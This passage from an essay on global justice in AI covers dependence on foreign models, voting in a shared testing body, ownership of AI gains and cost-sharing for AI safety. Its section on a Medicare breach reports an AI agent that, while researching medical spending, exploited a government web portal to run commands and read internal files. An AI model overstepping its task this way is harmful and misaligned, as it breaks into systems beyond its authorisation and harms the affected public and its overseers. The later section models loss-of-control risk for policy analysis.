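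Dependence on foreign AI closely fits this account. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to the most capable models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, without notice and regardless of alliances, as the United States showed in June 2026. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a set of proposals for the G7 by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, similarly calls access "fragile and reversible".

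Being dependent in this way is different from being poor. Suppose C gains its $20bn a year by using A's newest model, which A can switch off at any time. C could instead run an older, openly released model on its own computers and gain $14bn. Switching would cost C $6bn a year in income. A republican would also count a benefit to C, because A could no longer shut down the systems in C's clinics at will. C might still prefer the extra money, but it would give up some independence to get it.

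Rich countries can be dominated too. Woodward and Rogoyski class every country except the United States and China as dependent to some degree, and many of those countries are wealthy. Generosity may make dependence worse. If A doubled the free services it gave C, C's income would rise, but A could do more damage by withdrawing them. Rawls's concern about fair dealing was that C might be unable to refuse A's terms, but a republican would object to C's dependence even if A never meant to ask for anything.

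The remedy is to constrain A's power, which does not require making the two countries equally rich or strong. Bioni and colleagues recommend binding rights of access, clauses that guarantee continuity of service, and infrastructure that several countries govern together. A treaty might let A withdraw a model only for listed safety reasons, with a right of appeal to an independent panel. But if A could break the treaty without penalty, C would still depend on A's goodwill. A could make its promise more credible by leaving $10bn with a neutral bank, which would pay the money to C if A broke the rules.

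C cannot realistically build its own frontier models instead. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, the cost would be 8 to 43 times as high after three years. They recommend a mixture of negotiated guarantees, openly released models, pooled regional capacity and domestic control over the computers that run the models.

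### A vote in the testing body

C has a good case for some say in the body's decisions, because its clinics must obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* uses the term "global democratic deficit" for the gap between those who make transnational rules and the individuals who must follow them. Giving C's government a vote would narrow that gap only if the government represented C's people.

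The value of a vote depends on the voting rule. Here are three possibilities, with votes in the third based on ordinary income:

| Rule | Votes of A, B and C | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | Any two countries |
| Votes by frontier computing, simple majority | 90%, 10%, 0% | A alone |
| Votes by income, two-thirds majority | 65.6%, 32.8%, 1.6% | A with B, or A with C |

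Under the second rule, B's votes give it no power. Under the third, C has as much power with 1.6% of the votes as B has with 32.8%, because A needs only one other vote to pass a measure, and it can come from either B or C. B and C still can't pass anything that A opposes.

Cohen and Sabel's standard of inclusion does not clearly require any of these rules, since a body could give weight to C's interests without giving C a third of the votes. A republican would look for checks on A, and would probably think even equal votes were not enough, because A and B could then outvote C every time. C would also need a right to hear the reasons for a decision and to appeal it.

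Risse also thinks that giving a state a seat is not enough. He argues that anyone who owes a duty of justice must explain to the people concerned how they are meeting it. He also thinks that rich members of the WTO must give poor members the financial and logistical support they need to take part. In the testing body, this would mean paying for C's delegates and technical advisers. He does not recommend global democracy, because he thinks we know too little about what such a world would be like to aim for it.

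Chilton and Davis (2012), in *Equality, Procedural Justice, and the World Trade Organization*, support fair procedures for a different reason. They reject the "exporting strategy" of applying a principle of equality from domestic politics to international bodies. Equality among citizens matters partly because they govern themselves together, and WTO members do not. But if an international body creates a risk of coercion or deception, egalitarian procedures can protect its members. In the testing body, A's companies might hide bad results, so C would need access to the test data and enough time for its own experts to study them.

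### The findings and the AI gains

Nearly all these views support C's claim to the findings. C's testers helped produce them, its clinics must follow the rules based on them, and its people may need them for their safety. Access to the findings also lets C check what A tells it about a model. The main exception is reports that explain how to carry out an attack. The body could reasonably keep those details secret and give C the software updates that prevent the attack, as long as A and B accepted the same restriction.

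States that receive the same reports will not all benefit equally. If A's engineers use the reports to prevent $20bn of losses, B's prevent $9bn and C's only $1bn, C has full access to the reports but gets a thirtieth of the total benefit. This difference is partly reasonable, because C has fewer computers to protect. But if C's hospitals remain exposed because they have nobody to install the updates, a fair return for C's contribution might include paying for staff to do it.

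A claim to the AI gains is much harder to support. Most of the $1,000bn comes from what companies build and sell, and the testing body contributes only a little to it. A share in the body therefore gives C a claim to the $30bn of prevented losses and perhaps to the $40bn that depends on the body's approval. Under Risse's trade principle, if workers in C added $3bn of value to A's models by labelling data but received only $1bn, on terms they had not freely accepted, they might also have a claim to some of the remaining $2bn. On a republican view, a gap in income matters mainly when it gives one side power over the other.

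Valentini's view could support a broader claim for C, because the world's economic rules are also a form of systemic coercion. But C would have that claim even if no testing body existed.

### Whether these views rely on coercion after all

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the views based on cooperation avoid relying on coercion. Moellendorf requires an association that people cannot easily leave. Cohen and Sabel rely partly on the WTO's power to threaten countries with the loss of markets. Even Sangiovanni's public goods may involve a threat if people cannot live decently without them. Nagel and Blake could then say that they were right to treat coercion as the source of these duties, and that the only remaining disagreement is about how much coercion exists between states.

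*A Brief for Pluralism* tries to answer Sangiovanni's objection that if a state is justified in coercing its citizens, it is unclear why it should owe them equality as compensation. Similarly, a hiker who breaks into a cabin to escape a deadly storm must pay for the broken door, but she owes nothing extra for the intrusion, because it was justified. The manuscript replies that the state's coercion may be justified only on condition that it meets its distributive duties. It argues that people must be able to object to the rules they live under, so rulers must make sure people have the food, education and health care they need to do so. This duty is substantial but falls well short of equality.

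The same argument can also appeal to both cooperation and coercion, for different purposes. If C could easily leave the testing body and get equally good tests elsewhere, its agreement to a small share of the benefits would probably be enough to justify that share. Its agreement would justify much less if it could not leave. C would still have a claim to a fair return because it contributed, and A could not dismiss that claim by pointing out that C had agreed, because C had no alternative.

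A second objection in the encyclopedia is that these theories may not need a distributive principle. If the WTO forces an unsuitable development policy on weak states, it should stop, and one can explain why without a theory of equal shares. The same is true if A uses the testing body to keep B's models off the market.

But even if all such abuses stopped, the body would still have to decide who gets what. Suppose it can afford to test models in only ten languages a year, and the three countries use fifteen. If it always began with the richest country's languages, C's patients would often wait longest for safe models, even though nobody had threatened or deceived them. They could fairly object to that rule, and the body could not answer them without some principle for dividing what it provides.

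## Claims based on who made it

Most of the companies that produce the $1,000bn of AI gains in the example are in A, but many people outside A helped to make its models. People in A may think the companies' location entitles their country to keep the money, whatever institutions it shares with C. If making the models creates a claim to the gains, though, the contributors outside A have a claim too.

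### Nations and their own choices

The political philosopher David Miller, who doubts that anyone can compare opportunities across cultures, also argues that nations are responsible for the results of their own choices. He separates two kinds of responsibility, according to *National Responsibility and Global Justice by David Miller*, a review of his main book on the subject (Akhtar, 2009). Outcome responsibility is responsibility for the results of one's own decisions and actions. Remedial responsibility is the duty to put a bad situation right, and it can fall on those who caused the situation, benefited from it or are simply able to help.

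Suppose that for 20 years A's voters spent $50bn a year, or $500 per person, on research, universities and power stations, while B's voters spent the same amount on earlier retirement. If A now had to share its AI gains until the two countries were equally rich, B's people would enjoy the benefits of A's investment as well as their own earlier retirement. According to *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008), Miller makes a similar objection to global equality, that it would overburden the most productive countries and discourage every country from taking responsibility for its own future.

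C never had this choice, because $50bn is a quarter of its ordinary income. Miller's argument therefore justifies A's lead over B much better than its lead over C. Even against B, it justifies only the part of the lead that came from A's decisions. Some of the lead may have come from a larger home market or a language that most of the internet happened to use.

It is also unclear why everyone in A should share the credit, including, say, a retired nurse who always voted against the research budget. Miller offers two models of collective responsibility. In a like-minded group, those who act have the support of others who share their aims. In a cooperative practice, people share responsibility because they take part in a common scheme and benefit from it. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that neither model fits a nation, partly because like-mindedness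 becomes too vague in a large group to explain what anyone does. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, thinks the models fail for groups of any size.

The cooperative model does give the nurse some claim, since her taxes helped pay for the universities. But Miller also holds nations responsible for their past injustices, because the living inherit the benefits of what earlier generations did. If A takes credit for the laboratories that earlier generations built, it must also accept responsibility for their colonies.

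Miller does think that C's people have some claims. Akhtar lists three sources of duties to the global poor in Miller's theory: past injustice, unfair terms of cooperation between nations, and poverty itself. She asks why poverty itself should require only the protection of basic rights, and finds no clear answer in the book.

### The maker's property

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought individuals have rights that do not come from any government, and that these rights forbid sacrificing one person to benefit others (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). In his most famous example, everyone starts with whatever share you consider fair, and then a million fans each pay the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. Chamberlain is now $250,000 richer, but nobody has forced or cheated anyone, so Nozick sees no injustice.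 An AI company with millions of willing subscribers could make the same argument. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026) defends the example against two standard objections and concludes that there is no case for redistribution.

The example assumes that the original shares were fair, which C's people would deny. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also object that even if people own themselves and their talents, they don't necessarily own what they make, because a property right imposes a duty on everyone else to leave the thing alone. A libertarian has to explain how one company's work can create such a duty for a programmer in C who has never dealt with the company.

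Nozick himself accepted some limits on property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he says nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, because this leaves others worse off than if he had not taken it. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it on his own terms, since without him others would have no drug. But someone else would probably have discovered it eventually. Nozick therefore suggests a patent should last roughly as long as an independent discovery would have taken.

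This could make the exclusive claim to an AI model quite short. If a company in B would have built the same model 18 months later, the company in A could forbid copying for about 18 months. After that, C's police would have no good reason to arrest a programmer for copying it. The company in A might still earn money for longer by keeping its methods secret, because Nozick does not require inventors to teach anyone.

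Another defence of large profits is that they pay for investment. Suppose a company spends $100bn on a project that has an even chance of failing completely. To earn an average return of 10%, it needs $220bn if the project succeeds. If the project brings in $500bn, the company did not need the other $280bn as an incentive. A government that knew the odds investors had faced could tax all of that $280bn without discouraging the project. But governments do not know those odds, and investors will invest less if they expect heavy taxes on the winners and no relief for the losers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers should get a fair return, for moral as well as practical reasons. The Universal Declaration's article on sharing the benefits of science also protects the material interests of authors.

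### From the company to its host state

None of this shows that A, as a country, owns what its companies make. Under Nozick's argument, A's government could claim only what it needs to protect people's rights, and A's poor would have no better claim to the profits than C's poor. Someone who wants to divide AI profits among A's citizens under the difference principle therefore cannot also use Nozick's argument to deny foreigners a share.

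In practice, much of the profit does not reach the host country's public. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models the share of income from AI capital that a government collects through taxes, ownership and similar means. The main calculation puts the US government's share at about 15%. If A's companies earned $400bn of such income, its public would receive $60bn at that rate and $132bn at Nayebi's alternative rate of 33%. The rest would go to the companies' owners, who might include a pension fund in B.

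A's government has a better claim as a contributor. It may have provided courts, roads, schools and research grants that the companies needed to succeed. Foreign governments can make the same claim if they educated the engineers or paid for some of the science.

Miller (2009), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, has a different reason for dealing with states. He divides the costs of fighting climate change among them first because they can coordinate what their people do. This explains why one might bill A's government, but being able to coordinate a company does not mean the government made the company's products.

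### The shared stock of knowledge

Modern AI uses binary logic that Leibniz and Boole developed long before computers existed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that every advanced technology depends on a "global tree of knowledge" in this way, so no company can claim all the credit. They make the argument in two forms, one about a common practice we have inherited and one about the people who contribute to it now.

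One view holds that science is a common practice, which generations of people have kept going for everyone's benefit, and that those who draw on its shared stock of knowledge should add to it. Scientists usually do this by publishing their results. Some AI research may be too dangerous to publish, so a developer might have to provide useful services instead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would also put some of the profits into health and education, since many people who could have become inventors grew up without the means to do so.

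Nozick rejects debts of this kind. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it. You sometimes open your window to enjoy the music, and after 138 days your turn comes. He says you don't have to take the turn, because you never agreed to the scheme and may prefer a free day to a year of entertainment. Similarly, someone who throws books into your house cannot demand payment for them. He concludes that we owe no "general floating debt" for the language and institutions that long-forgotten people left us.

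Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies do not benefit passively. They gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, and keeping that knowledge available takes a large, publicly funded effort. Such a company is less like the person at the window than someone who takes a van to a free library, borrows every book and sells the summaries.

This is a good answer to Nozick's examples, but he also argues that people do not owe one person for benefits that another provided. Boole is dead, and a farmer in C is not his heir. The debt must therefore be to the practice of science, and A could meet much of it by publishing more research or funding its own universities. The argument is a strong objection to companies that build on open research and then keep their own results secret without good reason. It is a weaker reason to send money to C, unless C's schools are a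 good place to find future scientists.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point out that Nozick was writing about debts that others may enforce. A company might have a duty of fairness that nobody may force it to carry out, which would support a donation but not a tax. A strict libertarian can rely on this distinction, but most people in A cannot, because they already accept taxes on companies to pay for roads and pensions.

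According to the argument about present contributors, everyone who contributes to AI should get a fair return, including miners, teachers, power workers and people who post text online. Companies already pay wages and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these reward everyone fairly.

Nozick describes most cooperation as a chain of voluntary sales, in which each worker is like a small firm. If the miner has sold the ore and the smelter has sold the metal, each has already received the agreed price. This account works well when sellers have reasonable alternatives and badly when they have none, and it does not apply if there was no sale.

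### What other countries put in

Many people whose writing has trained AI models posted it online for other reasons and never agreed a price with any AI company. However, Sahebi and Formosa note that most AI is trained on largely English-language and Western material. If companies paid by the quantity of text, most of the money would go to countries that are already rich.

People who label data are paid, but sometimes very little. The Kenyan workers, for example, earned less than $2 an hour. Sahebi and Formosa cite further research that found insecure work and harsh discipline at data-labelling centres in Kenya and Uganda. In Latin America, and especially Venezuela, labellers had few other job options, which weakens the reply that they agreed to the pay. The well-paid engineering jobs are almost all in rich countries.

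We can measure wages and hours, but we cannot tell from these how much a company has underpaid someone. Suppose a labeller in C earns $2 an hour, the same work would pay $20 in A, and her next-best job pays $1.50. She earns $18 an hour less than she would in A, but 50 cents more than in her next-best job. The same problem affects an estimate, cited by Sahebi and Formosa, that poorer countries lost $242tn to richer ones through unequal trade between 1990 and 2015. The estimate values poorer countries' work and materials at rich countries' prices, but people disagree about whether those are the right prices. It also covers all trade, not just AI.

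Nvidia's 2024 report lists 237 smelters and refiners in its mineral supply chain, and 37 of them, or about 16%, obtained material from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. The region therefore contributes to AI chips, but a count of plants does not measure how much metal came from there or what it was worth.

Credit for research is even harder to divide. If state C spends $50,000 on educating an engineer who then moves to state A and helps to build a model worth $1bn, we know what C paid but not how much of the $1bn to credit to C. The same is true of a public grant for a mathematical discovery that becomes useful 40 years later.

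Better records would not solve this completely, because several inputs can all be necessary. If either A's engineers or public science had been missing, there would be no model, so each seems responsible for the whole $1bn. The Shapley value, a standard formula in game theory, averages what each input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. With two necessary inputs, each gets half the credit. If we list electricity as another necessary input, each gets a third. Public science's share therefore depends on how many other inputs we choose to list.

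### From minerals to knowledge

Common ownership avoids the need to measure contributions. Nobody made the copper in the ground, so it is hard to see why anyone should have a better original claim to it than anyone else. Thomas Paine wrote in 1797 that the uncultivated earth belonged to everyone. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so those who hold more than their share must compensate the rest. Risse requires only that everyone can meet their basic needs from those resources.

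Pogge proposed a global resources dividend in the 1990s. Countries would keep control of their resources but pay a small charge on what they used or sold, and the money would go to the world's poor. He estimated that a 1% charge could raise $300bn a year, or $250 for each person in the poorest fifth of humanity.

These proposals can have opposite effects on a poor mining country. Suppose the ore used in AI chips is worth $6bn a year in the ground, and all of it lies in C. An equal three-way split would take $4bn from C and give it to A and B. A 1% dividend would raise only $60m, but C's poor would receive it. Both sums are tiny compared with the $1,000bn in AI gains, because engineers and factories add most of the value later. A large claim on those gains would have to rest on common ownership of knowledge as well as minerals.

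In *Is There a Human Right to Essential Pharmaceuticals?*, Risse (2008) compares natural resources with an "Intellectual Common" of ideas, to which all of humanity would have equal ownership rights. He concludes that private intellectual property must not unduly limit access to essential medicines. He draws on the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who argued that nobody may make the sea private property.

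The comparison has two weaknesses. First, people make knowledge, so its makers may have a special claim to it that nobody has to copper. This matters less for very old ideas, whose makers are dead and mostly gave them away, than for last year's research. Second, Steiner's payments compensate people for being shut out of something. When A uses a tonne of copper, C cannot use it, but A does not shut anyone out of Boole's logic by using it.

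Common ownership of ideas is therefore mainly an argument against restricting their use. It supports short patents and open research, and it would help the programmer in C. An argument for sharing A's profits with C needs the further premise that freedom to use a theorem is worth little to people without computers. That premise is true, but it is about what C's people lack rather than what they own.

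### Dividing a fifth of the gains

Suppose the three countries nevertheless agree to treat 20% of all AI gains as the return on common knowledge and to divide it equally per head. The 20% is an assumption, since nobody can measure the true figure. The fund would hold $200bn, and each country would receive about $67bn.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in | $160bn | $36bn | $4bn |
| Receives | $67bn | $67bn | $67bn |
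| Net result | −$93bn | +$31bn | +$63bn |
| Net result per person | −$933 | +$307 | +$627 |

B gains even though it is a developer state and its people are 20 times as rich as C's. The calculation excludes ordinary income. A country gains if its AI gains per head are below the average of about $3,333, and B's are $1,800.

The same is true of a rich country that builds no frontier models. If country D joins with 100 million people, the same ordinary income as A, and AI gains of $100bn, the fund grows to $220bn and each country receives $55bn. D pays in $20bn, for a net gain of $35bn. C's net gain falls from $63bn to $51bn, because D's people own as much of the common knowledge as C's do.

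D's windfall follows from the principle, though it may look absurd. Siblings who inherit a house in equal shares split the rent equally, even if one is a millionaire. If we object to D's $35bn, we probably care more about need than about ownership.

Dividing the benefits strictly by contribution could be even worse for C. If C had produced 1% of the world's science and training data, and the original $200bn fund rewarded countries in proportion, C would receive $2bn after paying in $4bn, a net loss of $2bn. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that because nobody can trace contributions in detail, the best practical course is to spread the benefits to everyone. But not knowing the exact shares is no reason to think they are equal, and C's share is very likely smaller than A's. The equal split therefore has to be justified by common ownership, or by concern for C's people regardless of what they contributed.

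Under a claim based on need, C would be owed enough to bring everyone there up to a threshold of basic capabilities. If that took $90bn a year, A's $93bn would cover it, provided B took none of it. Under the equal split, C gets $63bn, which is $27bn too little. If C later became as rich as A, its claim based on need would end, but its share of the fund would continue for as long as AI made money. If a drought doubled the cost of meeting C's needs, the fund would pay C no more than before.

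## Who should pay for AI safety

Whoever controls an AI model profits from it but also exposes other people to its risks. Statists and cosmopolitans disagree less about the risks than about the profits, because both accept a duty not to harm or endanger people in other countries. Even Nagel, a statist, accepts this duty. It requires A to make its models safe, but does not settle how A, B and C should divide the $60bn annual cost of their joint safety programme.

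### The no-harm rule

International law contains a similar duty, which lawyers call the no-harm rule. In an early case, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible for the damage, even though a private company ran the smelter. In a 1949 case about mines that had killed 44 British sailors in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice ruled more broadly that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

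A government must take reasonable precautions against harm crossing its border, given how likely and how serious the harm is. This duty, called due diligence, does not require it to guarantee that no harm will occur. The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the main precautions in 2001. A state should assess a dangerous activity in advance, allow it only with a permit, and warn and consult the states it might affect. These precautions apply to activities with a small chance of disaster as well as those with a large chance of lesser harm.

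For A, due diligence might mean testing frontier models, licensing their developers and warning B and C about dangerous systems. If A did all this and an accident still happened, A would not have broken the rule, and C could not claim compensation under it. The Commission's articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, so they might not apply to a model that wrecked C's banking records. But in 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases, which every country emits, so the rule is not limited to pollution between neighbouring countries. The court described the standard of care as stringent.

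### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely on its own, broke into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent belonged to the American company OpenAI, which had asked it to research medical spending. According to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

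Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal and found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and a minister described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

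The delay was more serious. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. It did so by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message the next afternoon. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

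The United States probably did not break the no-harm rule, because the damage was slight and its government may not have known about the agent. But warning other states is one of the main precautions in the Commission's articles, and here a private company decided when to give that warning. An agent that damaged a hospital's systems could have gone unreported for just as long.

Criminal law did not fit the case well either. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to attribute these to the company, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did. Australia's federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation.

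The Australian government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a government review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. This would apply something like due diligence directly to companies. A court would examine the developer's precautions and would not need to find that the software had a guilty mind.

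Australia is rich enough to investigate a breach and write new laws, but it still has to consider how Washington will react. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australia's earlier rules for technology companies had angered the Trump administration. A country like C would have fewer investigators and more to lose from a quarrel with the state that supplies its AI.

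### Why compensation after the event is not enough

Liability law makes those responsible for harm pay for it afterwards. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains why this works badly for AI harms that cross borders. A court must settle whether it has jurisdiction and which country's law applies before it can consider who was at fault. In Tran's example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an openly released American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Insurance can compensate victims without resolving every question of fault, but many poor countries have weak insurance markets as well as weak courts.

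Liability also gives developers too little reason to prevent very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $500bn could cause $5,000bn of damage, liability gives it the same reason to be careful as if the damage were $500bn, because its shareholders would lose their whole investment in either case.

States have agreed on stricter rules for some dangerous technologies. International nuclear conventions make the operator of a reactor liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3m. Tran considers strict liability and shared compensation funds for AI but doubts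 that states in an AI arms race would agree to them.

A similar treaty for AI would give C a clear claim against A for traceable accidents. It would do little about damage that nobody could trace to a particular model, and nothing for the people an accident killed. States therefore also have to pay for safety in advance.

### Safety as a global public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies this idea to AI. If researchers in country A publish a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its users, country B can use the method without taking anything away from A. If the method makes a worldwide disaster less likely, country C is safer too, even if it paid nothing. A developer can keep the method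 secret, but it can't exclude others from the lower risk.

States underpay for AI safety because much of the benefit goes to other states. Suppose $1bn of safety research would prevent expected losses of $0.6bn in country A, $0.4bn in country B and $0.3bn in country C. Together they would gain $1.3bn for $1bn, but no country would get its money back if it paid alone, and each would gain most if the other two paid. Companies face the same problem, because they bear the costs of safety work but share the benefits with everyone.

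Sometimes a single state has enough at stake to pay alone. If the research prevented $1.2bn of losses in A, A would profit from funding it whatever B and C did. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power might provide some AI safety this way, perhaps through standards that mainly serve its own interests.

Calling AI safety a public good can also obscure who is responsible for it. A factory that stops poisoning a river benefits everyone downstream, but it isn't entitled to charge them for the clean water. Similarly, much of the $60bn would reduce dangers that A's and B's own companies create. Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating safety as a collective responsibility must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and their host states.

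Which part of safety the money buys also matters. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished goods that depend on the best single effort from goods that depend on the weakest. Safety research is mostly a best-effort good, since everyone can use a published discovery. Applying that research is closer to a weakest-effort good, because one careless developer may endanger people everywhere. A could therefore finance most of the research, but spending more at home could not make up for recklessness in B.

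### Who pays now

Public figures on safety spending are patchy, and some of the best come from one company, Anthropic. It reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Both figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally.

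These shares are well below what some have proposed. In 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had already secured to work on keeping superintelligent AI under control. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on monitoring their models, but it set no minimum for safety research.

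Governments also pay for AI safety. Britain, for example, put £100m in 2023 into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. By comparison, Anthropic spent $5.56bn on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If all the computing it did not use for paying customers had gone to research, 6% of that research computing would have cost roughly $240m for the quarter. This is a rough estimate because some of the computing served free users.

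Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated to slow frontier development. That would make sense if competition affects how much each company spends on a public good.

### Whether customers or research should give up computing power

Safety work also uses computer chips that a company could use for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe, subject to a limit on how much customers lose and a rule that no advance may arrive more than 12 months late.

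The model takes its main assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In 18 months, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of it. Some of the danger grows with the time spent at each level of capability, and some comes from each step to a higher level. If *h* is the first kind of danger, *k* the danger per step and *v* the speed of progress, the monthly hazard is

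(*h* + *kv*)e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Research that raises *S* by about 0.69 halves all later hazard, so knowledge is worth more if it arrives early. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% risk corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

More computing power for safety has diminishing returns. Half of the learning in Gan's baseline needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8%, almost three times as much, therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%. The risk still falls a good deal:

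| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up computing | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up more at the start and less later | 50% | Starts above a third | Rises over time | 51.0% |

Under each of the last two policies, customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months. Early safety work takes less of this value because the models are still weak and the company has fewer chips, and it protects people for longer.

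A company could instead take the computing power for safety work from capability research rather than from customers. This slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each dangerous level of capability arrives, but also keeps the world at each level for longer. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so each unit taken from research reduces total hazard by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

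Taking computing power for safety work from capability research can hurt customers more than taking it from their own share, because they wait longer for the finished system. The better source depends on whether the company can give its research chips to customers once the work is finished. If it can give them nearly all of these chips, delay does customers more harm, and the computing power for safety should come from their share. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. The break-even point is where customers would receive 63.5% of all computing power after the work ends. Larger safety programmes should draw more heavily on research, because each further cut to customers' share hurts them more.

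The answer also changes if research already uses more than about 64% of the chips. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety work should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true share for research may be below 64%.

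This result does not depend much on the 75% figure. If the full-speed risk is only 25%, the break-even point stays the same, and early safety work reduces the risk to 14%. The result depends much more on how quickly extra AI services lose value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than estimates. Different plausible assumptions about this can imply either that customers should always pay or that research always should.

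Gan does not say which companies or countries should bear the financial cost. But customers live in every country, so C could lose services even under a rule that charged it nothing. If C's AI gains fell by 11.5%, it would lose $2.3bn a year.

### Three rules from climate ethics

The main rules for dividing such costs come from philosophers' debate about climate change. In *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue argued from three everyday principles of fairness. People who have gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others should make up for it. Those with the most resources should normally contribute most to a common effort. And when there is plenty to go round, everyone should have at least enough for a decent life. Shue thought all three made industrialised countries responsible for most of the cost.

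The **contributor-pays** principle divides costs according to how much each party contributed to the risk. In climate ethics it is usually called the polluter-pays principle. Caney pointed out in 2005 that it leaves some costs uncovered, because many past polluters are dead, some could not have known that they were doing harm, and others are too poor to pay. He argued that the most advantaged people should cover the remaining costs.

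**Beneficiary-pays** divides the cost by share in the gains. It can assign costs even when the original polluters are dead, since people alive today still benefit from the factories their ancestors built. The main objection is that benefiting from something does not make a person responsible for it. The principle can also charge the wrong party, since a developer that gives away a dangerous model may gain very little from it and so pay very little.

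Under **ability-to-pay**, each state's share depends on its wealth, usually with an exemption for the poor. This protects those who could not afford to contribute, but it does not account for who caused the problem. A state with a given income pays the same whether its companies are careful or reckless.

The climate treaty of 1992 combined these ideas in a formula, "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under it, every country must help protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead. The formula leaves open whether they should lead because they caused more of the problem or because they can better afford it. At the Rio summit that year, the United States said it accepted no legal liability under a similar principle.

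The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the formula strictly by setting binding targets only for developed countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty on such terms, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country makes a pledge but chooses what to pledge.

### Where the comparison with emissions fails

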